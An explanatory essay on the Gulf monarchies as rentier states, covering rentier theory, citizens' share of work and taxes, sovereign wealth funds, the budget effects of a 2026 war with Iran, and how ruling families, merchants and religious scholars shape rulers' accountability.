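# Gulf rentier states: governments that depend little on their citizens' work and taxes

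## What is a rentier state, and which Gulf states are meant?

A rentier state lives mainly on rents that foreign buyers pay directly to its government. Rent here means income from owning a scarce resource rather than from producing something, and in the Gulf the resource is mostly oil and gas. The standard examples are the six monarchies that founded the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a regional bloc on the Arabian Peninsula, in 1981: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Their governments take little tax from citizens and give them a good deal in public jobs, cheap services and transfers, while foreigners do most of the work. Scholars have argued for decades about how this affects the influence of ordinary citizens, and some writers on AI now look to the Gulf to see what politics might be like in an economy where machines do most of the work.

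The arrangement is fairly recent. Before oil, the region lived on pearling, transit trade and some farming. Drillers sank the first well in Bahrain in 1931, and large exports followed after the Second World War (Hanieh 2015, *Capital, Labor, and State*). Hereditary rulers already governed most of the territory, and their families still hold the top offices. Saudi Arabia and Bahrain have kings, Kuwait and Qatar have emirs, and Oman has a sultan. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates under a president from Abu Dhabi.

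| State | Ruling family | Total population, 2024 | Citizens | Citizens' share | Main source of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Al Saud | 35,300,280 | 19,635,258 | 55.6% | Oil |
| UAE | Al Nahyan (Abu Dhabi), Al Maktoum (Dubai), others in the smaller emirates | 11,294,243 | not published | not published | Oil, investment income |
| Oman | Al Said | 5,203,674 | 2,955,171 | 56.8% | Oil and gas |
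| Kuwait | Al Sabah | 4,881,254 | 1,566,168 | 32.1% | Oil |
| Qatar | Al Thani | 3,143,491 | not published | not published | Natural gas, oil |
| Bahrain | Al Khalifa | 1,588,670 | 739,736 | 46.6% | Oil |

The population figures come from *GCC*, a table that the Gulf Labour Markets, Migration and Population programme (GLMM) compiled from national statistics for mid-2024 (the end of 2024 for Kuwait). GLMM notes that Qatar and the UAE do not publish population figures by nationality, and by March 2026 the sources behind its earlier estimates had become unavailable. Older estimates usually put citizens at around a tenth of the population in both countries.

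A citizen holds the state's nationality, while "residents" includes both citizens and foreigners. Saudi Arabia has far more citizens than the other five states combined, so most Gulf citizens are Saudi. This is easy to forget because much of the open political conflict that scholars have been able to study took place in Kuwait, which has about a million and a half citizens.

### What makes a state a rentier state

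The economic concept of rent is much older than the oil trade. Adam Smith observed that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent is the result of high prices. Suppose a barrel of oil costs 10 dollars to bring up and sells on the world market for 70. The 60-dollar difference is rent, which exists because the country owns the field and the rest of the world wants the oil, not because anyone worked for it. If the price fell to 30 dollars, the rent would shrink to 20.

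In 1970 the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy applied the idea to a whole state, using Iran under the shah as the case. Mahdavy's definition, which Hanieh quotes, covers countries that regularly receive "substantial amounts of external rent", meaning payments from foreign individuals, firms or governments. Mahdavy worried mainly about development. A government with such an income could launch big spending programmes without taxing anyone, a condition Mahdavy called "fortuitous étatisme" (roughly, state direction of the economy by luck). It would be tempted to pay for consumption and neglect industry, though Mahdavy held that it could choose to put the money into factories and schools.

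The political theory took shape in a 1987 volume, the Istituto Affari Internazionali's *The Rentier State*, under two editors: Hazem Beblawi, an economist who later became prime minister of Egypt, and Giacomo Luciani, an Italian political economist. In a chapter that also appeared as an article, Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, set four conditions:

1. Rents predominate in the economy. Every economy has some rent in it, so Beblawi left the cut-off to judgement.
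2. The rent comes from abroad. A landlord who lives off local tenants needs tenants who produce something. A country that lives off foreign oil buyers can get by without a strong productive sector at home.
3. Only a few people generate the rent, and the majority distribute or spend it. This rules out a country that lives on tourism, because tourism puts a large part of the population to work.
4. The government is the principal recipient.

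The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all four conditions easily. Oil brought in more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and employed 2 or 3 per cent of their workforce. The fourth condition probably matters most for politics, because if private landowners collected the oil money, the government would have to tax them to get it, and they could bargain over the terms.

Luciani distinguished production states from allocation states. A production state draws its income from the domestic economy. To spend more it has to tax more, and to keep taxing more it needs the economy to grow, so it has a stake in what its people produce. An allocation state receives its income from abroad and decides who gets it. Gray, in *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*, quotes Luciani as saying that when the money comes from foreigners, "allocation is the only relationship" a state needs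 with the domestic economy. Luciani added that such a state could manage with an expenditure policy and no economic policy.

These definitions don't require the income to come from oil. In *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, Daoud reduces Beblawi's conditions to three: the income comes from outside the country, takes little work to earn, and goes mainly to the government. Daoud finds that the returns on sovereign wealth funds, the state-owned portfolios in which Gulf governments invest their surpluses, also meet these conditions. Bahrain has found another source in land sales. Its oil rents fell from about 30 per cent of GDP in the early 1990s to under 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Over roughly the same period, it enlarged its territory by 14 per cent by filling in the sea, and sold plots to foreign developers.

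Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, an Emirati academic, argues that the Gulf economies are now "post-rentier" because oil matters less than it did, governments have begun to levy taxes, and they own some of the world's largest investment funds. Daoud replies that the taxes are small and that the funds extend the rentier model beyond oil. Against the claim that oil matters less, Daoud cites the International Monetary Fund's estimates of the oil price at which Gulf exports cover imports and the money that foreign workers send home. Weighted by the size of each economy, that price rose from 47 dollars a barrel in 2016 to 64 in 2024. It is only a rough measure of dependence on oil, because importing steel for a building boom raises it even if other industries are growing. But Daoud's argument about the funds looks right, because a government that replaces oil royalties with dividends from abroad has no more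 need of its citizens' work or taxes than before.

### Why rents might free a government from its citizens

From this account of revenue, rentier theorists derive a claim about power. It has four parts.

In the usual telling of European history, people who paid taxes demanded a say in government in return. Beblawi argued that Gulf citizens, who paid virtually nothing, were "far less demanding in terms of political participation". The budget became a list of promises to spend. His argument combines a psychological idea with a strategic one. The psychological idea is that people who have not paid do not feel cheated when the money is misused. The strategic idea is that, whatever they feel, people who pay no tax cannot put pressure on the government by withholding it.

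Rentier states' spending is supposed to buy consent. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the state buy land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to the market, and within two decades Qatar and the UAE had copied the method. For everyone else there were government jobs. Beblawi described a hierarchy of rentiers with the state at the top, in which each layer lived off the one above and had a reason to preserve the system. When Kuwait's unofficial stock exchange, the Souk al-Manakh, crashed in 1982, the government compensated "small investors", a category that included anyone owed up to 2 million dinars (6.75 million dollars). Beblawi thought all this bred a "rentier mentality", in which people stop connecting reward with work or risk and come to see income as a matter of luck or position, but this claim about character is much harder to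 establish than the claims about money.

Rents also pay for police, soldiers and informers. Michael Ross, an American political scientist, called this the "repression effect" in a widely cited 2001 article. He also described a "rentier effect", in which low taxes keep people quiet, and a "modernization effect", in which rents hold back the education, urban growth and specialised occupations that elsewhere tend to produce political demands. A government funded by taxes can also pay for a large police force, but it has to raise the money from the people it polices.

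The last part concerns groups that might organise against a ruler, such as merchants, unions, professional bodies and tribes. If they depend on the state for licences, contracts or salaries, they have something to lose by speaking up. In the Gulf of the 1980s, the law let foreign companies sell only through local agents, so a merchant family's fortune might rest on the right to import one brand of car. Hanieh, who criticises the theory for neglecting class, uses the term "vertical segmentation" for the pattern that rentier scholars see, in which tribes, sects and business families compete for money from the state and so have trouble uniting against it.

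These parts can fail separately or together. New taxes would weaken the first without affecting the police budget, whereas a long slump in the oil price would strain both the spending and the police. Luciani suggested in 1994 that a fiscal crisis might push such states towards democracy.

### The people who do the work

This arrangement depends on foreigners doing much of the work. Under the sponsorship system, or kafala, a foreigner may live and work in a Gulf state only with a local sponsor, the kafil, who is usually the employer. In the system's classic form, workers needed the sponsor's consent to change jobs and, in some states, to leave the country. Governments have since loosened some of these rules. Qatar, for example, stopped requiring an employer's permission to change jobs in 2020. Beblawi described a commercial variant in which a citizen lent his name to a foreigner's business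 for a share of the proceeds, and so earned rent from his nationality. Gulf governments still class foreigners as temporary workers, according to the Migration Information Source, whereas immigrants in Europe or North America can often become citizens in time. Beblawi described expatriates as "part of the labor force but not of the society". They could stop the economy by striking, but they have no political rights and can lose their residence along with their job. Citizens, who have a recognised claim on the state, do comparatively little of the work.

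### Late rentierism

Read literally, the early theory describes a ruler who pays people off and then does as he pleases. By the 2000s this description fitted the Gulf badly. Kuwait had a combative parliament and the UAE had almost no equivalent, though both depended on oil. Governments spent the windfall of 2003 to 2008 far more carefully than that of the 1970s. Dubai had built an economy on trade, property and tourism, although the theory implied that a rentier state needed only an expenditure policy. Matthew Gray, a political scientist at the Australian National University, proposed the main revision for the region, first in a conference paper and then at length in *A Theory of "Late Rentierism" in the Arab States of the Gulf* (Gray, 2011).

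Gray argues that a late-rentier state still lives on rents and refuses to share real power, but now tolerates a little pluralism, such as weak legislatures and foreign television, and responds to what society wants. It opens itself to world trade while sheltering favoured local firms. It also pursues economic development through state-owned or state-controlled companies, and saves in sovereign wealth funds for when the oil runs out. Gray attributes these changes partly to population growth. The Saudi population roughly doubled in the three decades after 1980, so oil income per head never returned to its 1970s level, even in the boom. Young Saudis needed jobs that the state could no longer supply under the old bargain. The long slump in prices from the mid-1980s had also frightened governments into planning ahead.

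Gray's account of "late" rentierism describes the Gulf around 2010 more accurately than the account it replaced. But it is hard to say what behaviour would count against it as a theory, because a rentier government that ignores its people fits the classic model and one that listens to them counts as "late". Gray also infers responsiveness largely from policies, and a government may build an airline or create a legislature for reasons unrelated to what its citizens asked for.

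### Leverage, accountability and responsiveness

Gray writes that these states must be "politically responsive, yet not democratic". Their citizens are less like a tenant than like someone living rent-free in a relative's flat. If a landlord ignores a tenant's broken boiler, she can withhold the rent or move out. This gives her leverage, the ability to harm the interests of someone who ignores her. The landlord is also accountable, because she can take him to a housing tribunal, where he must explain himself and is penalised if his explanation fails. Her cousin lives for free in a rich uncle's flat. When his boiler breaks, he mentions it over dinner, and the uncle sends a plumber the next morning. The uncle is responsive, meaning that he gives the cousin what he wants whether or not the cousin could have punished a refusal. The cousin may get hot water sooner than the tenant, but he has no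 leverage over the uncle, and no way to hold him to account, if the uncle decides to sell the flat.

People's leverage over a government comes from what they can withhold, such as work, tax, votes or obedience. A government can be accountable to voters (vertical accountability), to parliaments and courts (horizontal), or to the media and civil society (diagonal). It is responsive when its policy follows what citizens want, which can happen without leverage or accountability.

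The three are hard to tell apart when things go well. A ruler might raise civil servants' pay because he likes to be generous or because he fears a crowd outside the palace. Only cases in which rulers and citizens want different things can distinguish the two motives. Gray leans towards fear, since he holds that no regime can repress without limit and that even a rich one needs society to tolerate it. If he is right, Gulf citizens have some leverage. Rents remove the leverage that comes from work and taxes, but citizens can still withhold obedience, though this is dangerous and a ruler with a large police budget can make it more so.

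## How far do Gulf governments depend on citizens' work and taxes?

Gulf governments depend less on their citizens' work and taxes than most governments do, but the six states differ widely. Saudi Arabia has about 2.4 million citizens in private-sector jobs and a value-added tax (VAT) of 15 per cent, while Qatar has about 10,000 citizens in such jobs and no VAT.

### Who does the work

The six GCC economies had about 37.1 million workers in 2025, up from 27.7 million in 2021, according to GCC statistics centre figures in OER Live's *Number of Workers in GCC Countries Increase From 2021 to 2025*. Employment of foreigners grew about twice as fast as employment of citizens. Oman Observer's *GCC workforce reaches 31.8 million* (2025) covers an earlier release from the centre, which counted 5.6 million working citizens. That is about 18 per cent of the 31.8 million total, although the article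 gives 23.4 per cent.

The table below combines two sets of figures from GLMM. The state-by-state figures for citizens' share of all workers end in 2015, while the private-sector figures run to 2024.

| State | Citizens' share of all workers, 2015 | Citizens' share of private-sector workers, 2024 | Citizens in private-sector jobs, 2024 | Employed citizens outside the private sector, 2015 (estimate) |
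|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 43.3% | 20.3% | 2,408,160 | 65% |
| Oman | 19.2% | 22.0% | 404,716 | 48% |
| Bahrain | 26.5% | 18.1% (2023) | 101,522 (2023) | 50% |
| Kuwait | 14.4% | 4.2% | 73,741 | 80% |
| Qatar | 5.0% | 0.6% | 10,223 | 88% |
| UAE | no data | no data | no data | no data |

The last column is the number of citizens employed in 2015 minus the number in private jobs. Nearly everyone left over works for the government or a body it controls. The two series come from different national records, so the estimates could be off by several percentage points, but an error of that size would not explain the gap between Kuwait and Oman.

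The Oman Observer article also puts the public sector's share of employed citizens at 83.5 per cent. This fits Kuwait and Qatar, but it looks too high for the Gulf as a whole. Even without the UAE, the private-sector column adds up to about 3 million citizens, most of them Saudis. That is more than half of the 5.6 million citizens at work.

Saudi Arabia raised the number of citizens working in private firms from 1.7 million in 2015 to 2.4 million in 2024. But their share of private jobs peaked at 23.6 per cent in 2021 and then fell, because employers took on more than 3 million additional foreigners in three years. In Oman, citizens' share of private jobs rose from 13 to 22 per cent between 2015 and 2024, though part of that rise reflects a change of data source in 2020.

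The number of citizens a government employs is only a rough guide to how much it depends on their work. A few hundred oil engineers might matter more than 10,000 clerks. Public jobs in the Gulf are also partly a way to distribute oil money. Noria Research's *Citizenship Rent and GCC Development Models* uses spending on public wages and subsidies as a rough measure of what the state distributes to citizens, and puts it at 71 per cent of Kuwait's budget in 2020/21. Average pay in the public sector is 97 per cent higher than in the private sector in Oman, and 15 per cent higher in Bahrain. If a ministry employs three people to do the work of one, a strike by two of them would do little to disrupt it, though all three would miss their salaries if they lost them.

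### The taxes that exist

Oil and gas supply most government revenue in the Gulf. In budgets from the last few years before the 2026 war with Iran, their share was roughly nine-tenths in Kuwait, four-fifths in Qatar, two-thirds in Oman and three-fifths in Saudi Arabia. Comparisons between states are approximate because the data differ in coverage. The IMF's *Enhancing Resilience to Global Shocks* (2025), a staff report on the six Gulf economies, covers all levels of government for Kuwait and the UAE but only central government for the other four. It includes sovereign wealth funds' investment income only for Kuwait and Oman. Kuwait's own budget excludes that income, which makes oil's share of revenue look larger than it is.

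Taxes bring in less than 5 per cent of GDP across the Gulf, according to IMF calculations that Daoud cites, against about 25 per cent in advanced economies and more than 15 per cent in emerging markets. Saudi Arabia, which has the highest VAT rate, collects more than this Gulf-wide figure. These are the main taxes:

| Tax | Where it applies | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | Saudi Arabia 15%, Bahrain 10%, UAE and Oman 5%; none in Kuwait or Qatar | Anyone who shops there, including migrants and tourists |
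| General corporate tax | UAE, 9% since June 2023; Oman, 15% | Owners of firms, and to some extent their staff and customers |
| Minimum tax on large multinationals | 15% since 2025 in every state except Saudi Arabia | Shareholders, many of them abroad |
| Personal income tax | None yet; Oman, 5% from 2028 on annual income above 42,000 rials (about 109,000 dollars) | Roughly the best-paid 1 per cent of residents, citizens and foreigners |

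Saudi Arabia taxes foreign owners' share of company profits, while Saudi owners pay zakat, a religious levy on wealth. The minimum tax on multinationals comes from an international agreement. If a large company pays less than 15 per cent in one country, the agreement lets other countries collect the difference. A Gulf government that charges the full 15 per cent therefore collects money that might otherwise have gone to a foreign government, at almost no cost to its own citizens.

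Rulers have presented even the broader taxes as a way to collect from foreigners. Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, said in 2021 that "the cash that the foreigner benefits from" would return to the government, which could spend it on schools, hospitals or citizens' salaries. In 2024 Kuwait was planning to raise petrol prices for foreigners only. Daoud, who reports both cases, thinks governments could design income taxes in the same way. Oman's income tax, passed in 2025, covers citizens too, but the threshold is so high that very few Omanis will pay it. Governments are cautious about taxing citizens partly because citizens object to new taxes.

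### What share of revenue comes from citizens?

The figure that matters for citizens' leverage is smaller than the tax share of revenue, because foreigners pay much of the tax. It can be written as

citizens' share of revenue = (T × b) / R

where T is tax revenue, b is the fraction of tax that citizens bear, and R is total government revenue.

Shortly before the war, roughly 60 per cent of Saudi Arabia's government revenue came from oil, 30 per cent from taxes and 10 per cent from fees and other income. Citizens would therefore supply at most 30 per cent of revenue through taxes, and only if they paid all of them. They make up 55.6 per cent of the population. A simplified estimate assumes that every Saudi tax falls on spending, as VAT does. If the average citizen also spends as much as the average foreigner, citizens pay 55.6 per cent of taxes (b = 0.556), which is about 17 per cent of revenue.

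Citizens probably spend more than that, since many migrants earn little and send much of it home. If the average citizen spends twice as much as the average foreigner, then b is (2 × 55.6) / (2 × 55.6 + 44.4), or about 0.71, and citizens supply 21 per cent of revenue. Accounting for migrants' spending therefore lowers citizens' share of revenue from 30 per cent to about 20.

The effect would be much larger in a state where citizens are a smaller share of residents. Foreigners made up 88 per cent of Qatar's residents in 2022, according to the Migration Information Source. If Qatar introduced VAT, its citizens would pay only 29 per cent of it, even if they spent three times as much per head as foreigners.

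If Saudi citizens could withhold a fifth of revenue, the government would have to take notice. But VAT is hard to withhold. Shops collect it, so people can refuse to pay only by not buying things. An income tax that people had to declare and pay themselves would be easier to refuse.

Much of the tax that citizens pay comes out of money the state paid them. Suppose a Saudi teacher earns 12,000 riyals a month from the government and spends all of it on taxed goods. She returns 1,565 riyals in VAT. If she resigned and stopped spending, the treasury would lose 1,565 riyals and save 12,000. The state might need her teaching, but it would be better off financially. A Saudi who works for a private firm and pays the same VAT does make the treasury richer, which is one way the move into private jobs could increase citizens' leverage.

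### One household's ledger

The same imbalance appears in the household accounts of a hypothetical Omani couple with three children and one government salary. The VAT rate and the public pay premium are real, and the other amounts are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Item | Rials a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Government salary | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Part of that salary above private-sector pay | 492 | The 97% pay gap |
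| Subsidised electricity, water and fuel | 40 | Assumed |
| Help with housing, such as land or a cheap loan | 60 | Assumed |
| Public schools and health care | 200 | Assumed |
| VAT paid | 38 | 5% tax included in 800 rials of shopping |
| Income tax paid, now and in 2028 | 0 | Salary below the threshold |

The family pays 38 rials in tax and receives benefits worth 300 rials if the whole salary counts as payment for work. If the premium over private pay is counted as a transfer too, the benefits come to 792 rials, about twenty times the tax. The second figure is probably too high, because the pay gap compares averages and government employees may be better educated than private ones. Both calculations leave out pension contributions, which pay for a later benefit.

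A Danish family also gets free schools and hospitals, but the Omani family pays the government unusually little in return. At the Saudi rate of VAT, the same 800 rials of shopping would include 104 rials of tax, nearly three times as much as in Oman but still far less than the benefits are worth. A family that lives on a private-sector wage would get the same public services but not the public-sector wage premium, and this difference is one source of inequality among citizens.

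### Are the Gulf states "post-rentier"?

Abdulkhaleq Abdulla's "post-rentier" claim is part of a broader idea, the "Gulf moment". According to Middle East Eye's *Has US war on Iran killed the 'Gulf moment'?*, this is the idea that the region's rise coincides with globalisation and depends on flows of energy, goods, capital and labour.

There is decent evidence that oil matters less than it did. The economy outside oil and gas grew by 3.7 per cent on average in 2024, according to the IMF, while production cuts held down oil output. Hotels, trade and construction now employ far more people than oil does. Since 2023, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia have also raised considerably more non-oil revenue, partly by widening the tax base and improving collection.

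Daoud's reply, which he published through Harvard's Belfer Center in May 2026, relies heavily on break-even prices. Besides the external break-even price, which rose between 2016 and 2024, he uses the fiscal break-even price, the oil price at which a government's budget balances. In simplified form,

break-even price = (spending − non-oil revenue) / barrels sold

A government that spends 300 billion dollars a year, raises 120 billion from sources other than oil and sells 2.5 billion barrels of oil needs a price of 72 dollars a barrel to balance its budget. Measured by this break-even price, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain became more dependent on oil after 2016, while the UAE, Oman and Qatar became less dependent. The break-even price for the Gulf as a whole rose.

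The break-even price depends partly on how much oil a government sells. If the government in the example agrees with other exporters to sell 10 per cent fewer barrels, its break-even price rises to 80 dollars, even though its spending and tax revenue haven't changed. Gulf producers did cut output in this period, so quotas may explain some of the increase. The price may also rise because a ruler with savings to draw on spends more. The break-even price shows how exposed a budget is to the oil market, which is related to, but not the same as, how far the state depends on rent.

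Daoud's argument is stronger on taxes, because the amounts are small and foreigners pay a good part of them. It is also strong on the wealth funds. The Gulf has four of the world's ten largest, and three of them manage nearly a trillion dollars each. In 2016 Mohammed bin Salman said the aim was to make "investments the source of Saudi government revenue". Kuwait's fund is one of the three. If it paid out 4 per cent of a trillion dollars a year, the government would receive 40 billion dollars, or about 25,000 dollars for each Kuwaiti citizen, and hardly any citizens would need to work to produce it.

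However, this argument applies only to money invested abroad, and the IMF notes that Gulf funds are investing more at home. A state-owned hotel in Saudi Arabia needs staff, guests and a working city around it, so its profits do not meet Beblawi's condition that rent comes from outside the country. If this shift continues, governments will have a larger stake in the domestic economy, as Luciani's production states do. But migrants could continue to do much of the work.

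Abdulla and Daoud partly measure different things. The Gulf economies produce much more besides oil than they used to, which supports Abdulla. But Gulf governments still get most of their income from sources other than citizens, and this matters more for judging how much influence citizens have.

Even before the war, the IMF thought some of these budgets could not last. It estimated that Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Saudi Arabia would eventually have to improve their budget balances by 6 to 18 per cent of non-oil GDP to leave later generations a fair share of the oil wealth. It recommended raising more revenue from outside oil and gas and phasing out energy subsidies, and citizens would bear part of the cost of both.

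### What the 2026 war did to revenue

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The IMF (2026) told reporters in April that Iran had attacked energy and transport facilities in the Gulf monarchies and that shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had nearly stopped. The strait, a narrow passage between Iran and Oman, normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil supply and a quarter of its liquefied natural gas trade. A ceasefire in April did not restore normal traffic. The seven OPEC+ producers around the strait pumped about 40 per cent less crude that month than in February, according to PwC (2026).

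A blockade cuts oil sales but raises the price, so its effect on a state's revenue depends on whether the state has another export route. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain have no coast beyond the strait. Saudi Arabia can send oil by pipeline to the Red Sea, the UAE has a pipeline to a port outside the strait, and Oman's main ports lie on the open ocean. The IMF's October forecasts follow this pattern closely. Gulf Times' *Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan GDP to contract 1.3% in 2026* (2026) reports that the IMF expected double-digit falls in GDP in Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar, milder recessions in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and no contraction in Oman. Salman's *From war shock to comeback* (2026) reports that the IMF forecast a fall of 4.8 per cent for the six together in 2026 and a rebound of 9.1 per cent in 2027. The rebound assumes that the conflict eases early in 2027.

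The Iran war quickly hurt Gulf governments' budgets. Qatar ran a deficit of 21.2 billion riyals (5.8 billion dollars) in the second quarter, its largest quarterly deficit since 2016 and almost double the previous quarter's (Sergie 2026, *Iran war blows hole in Qatar budget*). Most of its gas exports could not leave the Gulf. Gulf Daily News reported that the Saudi deficit more than doubled in the first quarter, although the war had begun only a month before the quarter ended. In the second quarter, the Saudi oil sector was 24.7 per cent smaller than a year earlier (Al-Monitor 2026, *Saudi Arabia's economy shrinks by 4.8% amid Iran war*).

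Governments can cover such deficits by borrowing, cutting spending or drawing on their funds. It is hard to establish how much they have drawn, because the funds publish little about deposits and withdrawals. Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf’s plans for life after oil* (2026) describes growing pressure on reserves that governments had set aside for the move away from oil exports. It also argues that the war is speeding up the world's switch to electricity, which would bring forward the fall in oil revenue that the reserves were meant for.

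The largest sovereign wealth funds could cover their governments' deficits for a long time. Qatar's held roughly 500 billion dollars before the war. Even if it earned nothing, it could cover a deficit of 5.8 billion dollars every quarter for more than twenty years. In October the IMF judged that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had enough in reserve to loosen their budgets for a while. A state with savings on this scale can lose most of its exports for months without needing money from its citizens, so it may not face the pressure to democratise that Luciani expected a fiscal crisis to bring.

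Bahrain is much weaker financially. Its government debt exceeds 130 per cent of GDP, and Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, considers its economy the most vulnerable in the region, according to Arab News' *Strong buffers support GCC stability as financial conditions tighten* (2026). If any of the six governments has to bargain with its citizens over taxes because it lacks money, it will most likely be Bahrain's.

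## What do Gulf rulers still need from their citizens?

Gulf rulers can pay their bills for years without asking citizens for money, but they still need most people to obey without constant force. They need soldiers and police, relatives and tribal leaders who will back them, religious scholars who will approve controversial decisions, and some way to learn what people are angry about. Gray (2016), in *Political Economy Dynamics in the Arab Gulf States*, calls Gulf elites "still not autonomous" for this reason. How much influence this gives citizens depends on whether they can withhold what a ruler needs and whether he can get it elsewhere.

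### Merchants before and after oil

Kuwait's merchants once paid for its government, and they had a say in it. The Al Sabah were one of several families that settled there in the early 18th century, and the others chose them to rule. According to Nosova's *The merchant elite and parliamentary politics in Kuwait* (2016), the ruler lived on customs dues, taxes and loans from merchants, who controlled trade and pearling. He had to consult the leading merchant families on major decisions, including war.

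The merchants could also leave. Between 1905 and 1908 Sheikh Mubarak raised customs duties several times and ordered all trade to pass through his own warehouses. In 1909 three prominent traders moved to Qatar and Bahrain in protest. A merchant who left could take many of the pearl divers with him, which reduced the ruler's income. Mubarak cancelled the new taxes and personally wrote to the three men to invite them back.

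The influence of Kuwait's merchants peaked in 1938. The ruler, Sheikh Ahmad, had signed an oil concession four years earlier and kept most of the payments, while Japanese cultured pearls were ruining the pearl trade. The merchants allied with discontented members of the ruling family, led by the ruler's cousin Abdullah al-Salim (Qatar Digital Library's *Kuwait's Majlis Movement*). Kuwait's leading families elected a fifteen-member legislative assembly, or majlis. It reformed the courts, schools and public finances within six months, but the ruler dissolved it when it tried to take control of the oil concession. The merchants had not allied with Shia or bedouin Kuwaitis, who stayed loyal to him.

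Jill Crystal, an American political scientist, used this history to explain how oil changed Gulf politics. *State formation and oil* (Crystal, 1990), the opening chapter of a book on Kuwait and Qatar, describes the settlement that followed as "a trade of wealth for formal power". The merchants withdrew from formal politics, and the rulers made sure that the merchants prospered, partly through the land purchases of the 1950s. Nosova reports that merchants' share of the beneficiaries rose from 15 per cent in 1953 to 79 per cent in 1961. *Kuwait after oil* (Crystal, 1990) describes how the ruler came to rely on his own relatives and the wider population instead of the merchants.

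Qatar had also depended on pearls, but its trade and its merchants were weak. After oil arrived, its ruler dominated the merchants far more thoroughly than Kuwait's did, though he had more trouble with his large family (Crystal (1990), in *Qatar*). Both countries received rents, so rents alone can't explain the difference. Crystal argues that oil strengthened rulers everywhere, but that the groups that had organised before it arrived affected who shared in the gains.

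Nosova's evidence suggests that the trade was looser than Crystal's phrase implies. British money had begun to make the ruler less dependent on the merchants after a treaty in 1899, decades before oil. The merchants also weren't as easy to buy off as the theory suggests. Many of them supported Arab nationalists who wanted an elected assembly in the 1950s, and merchant families later supplied almost half of the body that wrote Kuwait's constitution.

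The merchants also had no sure way to make the rulers keep the bargain. Kamrava, Nonneman and colleagues (2016) find that ruling families have moved heavily into business in every Gulf monarchy since the 1990s. Merchants, who could once have left with the pearl fleet, now compete with princes for state contracts.

### Relatives who can depose a ruler

Members of the ruling family took 12 of the 15 posts in Kuwait's first cabinet after independence, formed in January 1962, according to Country Studies, a series from the US Library of Congress. MERIP's *Class and State in Kuwait* (1985) reports that four old merchant clans supplied two thirds of cabinet members in the 1960s and 1970s. That share is hard to reconcile with the first cabinet, though merchants clearly kept some seats.

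Michael Herb, another American political scientist, argued in a 1999 book, *All in the Family*, that sharing out offices in this way keeps Gulf monarchies in power. A ruler's relatives can help him stay on the throne, back a rival or remove him. He gives them ministries and other senior posts in return for their cooperation. Once they hold the main offices, they have a common interest in preserving the family's rule, and they can replace a bad ruler without bringing down the monarchy. Herb calls this dynastic monarchy. According to McDuffee's review of the book, Herb argues that in other monarchies the king plays the army, parliament and parties off against one another, and the monarchy falls when he can no longer keep them in balance.

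Herb compared the six Gulf monarchies with seven that lacked family rule: Libya, Egypt, Iraq, Iran, Morocco, Jordan and Afghanistan. Five of the seven fell, including oil-rich Libya, Iraq and Iran, the country for which Mahdavy developed the idea of the rentier state. So rents clearly don't guarantee a ruler's survival. But it's hard to say how much of the Gulf monarchies' stability comes from family rule, because they also have small populations and powerful foreign protectors, and Morocco and Jordan have kept their kings without family rule.

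Since 1960, relatives of Gulf rulers have deposed a Saudi king, a sultan of Oman and two emirs of Qatar, and in 2006 Kuwait removed an emir who was too ill to rule (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). A Gulf ruler may therefore be accountable to his relatives while ordinary citizens have no way to remove him.

Even rulers' relatives probably have less leverage than they used to. *All the Kings' Sons*, an analysis by Kristin Smith Diwan of the Arab Gulf States Institute, describes how rulers in Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and Abu Dhabi have promoted their sons over brothers and cousins. Ruling families have also grown faster than the number of senior posts, many of which now go to technocrats. But the Saudi family won one concession in 2017. When King Salman made his son Mohammed crown prince, a new rule barred Mohammed from naming one of his sons as heir, though he may be able to change the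 rule once he is king.

### Why spending creates opponents

Oil money did not ensure loyalty in Saudi Arabia. In *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition*, Okruhlik (1999) found organised opposition there after the boom of the 1970s, and traced it to the way the government had spent the money. Who got a contract or a hospital often depended on family, region and religious branch, and those who got less had a grievance. The spending also gave some potential critics the means to organise.

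For example, the ruling family moved embassies and bank headquarters from the Hejaz, the old commercial region in the west, to Riyadh, where it had more support. The Hejazi merchants united around their regional identity. In the Eastern Province, Shia citizens worked in the oil industry but had few schools and hospitals. They rioted in 1979 and 1980 and received development money afterwards. Even the favoured businessmen and officials from central Arabia, whom the boom had enriched, worked together to resist economic restructuring when oil revenue fell in the 1980s.

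During that slump, the government stopped most construction but kept paying for mosques and Islamic universities, because it wanted religious support. By the early 1990s a quarter of university students attended religious institutions, and early opposition to the ruling family formed there. In May 1991, 453 religious scholars, judges and professors petitioned King Fahd for a consultative assembly, fair courts and a redistribution of wealth.

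The king responded with arrests and money. He cancelled two years of mortgage payments, at a cost of more than a billion dollars, and cut the price of state grain by a third to keep the bedouin loyal. He made these concessions when the government was short of money, which suggests that he took the discontent seriously.

Okruhlik explains why opposition can grow in a rich state and which divisions it is likely to follow, whereas the classic theory is mostly about how much money a ruler has. But her argument doesn't predict which groups will organise, since both favour and neglect can produce opposition. She also chose cases where trouble had occurred. In the neglected south-west, she found a lack of support for the state more than active resistance, though residents held a sit-in at a mosque in 1995 after the state reportedly seized a tribe's land.

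Her account also shows that the Saudi rulers depended on religious approval. The family's claim to rule rests largely on an alliance it made with a religious reformer in 1744. The family sought rulings from senior scholars before deposing a king in 1964, sending troops into Mecca's Grand Mosque against armed rebels in 1979, and admitting foreign soldiers in 1990. Yet the scholars owe their positions to the state. In 1992, when 107 scholars signed a still harsher list of complaints, seven members of the country's highest religious council refused to condemn it. Fahd replaced all seven with more agreeable men.

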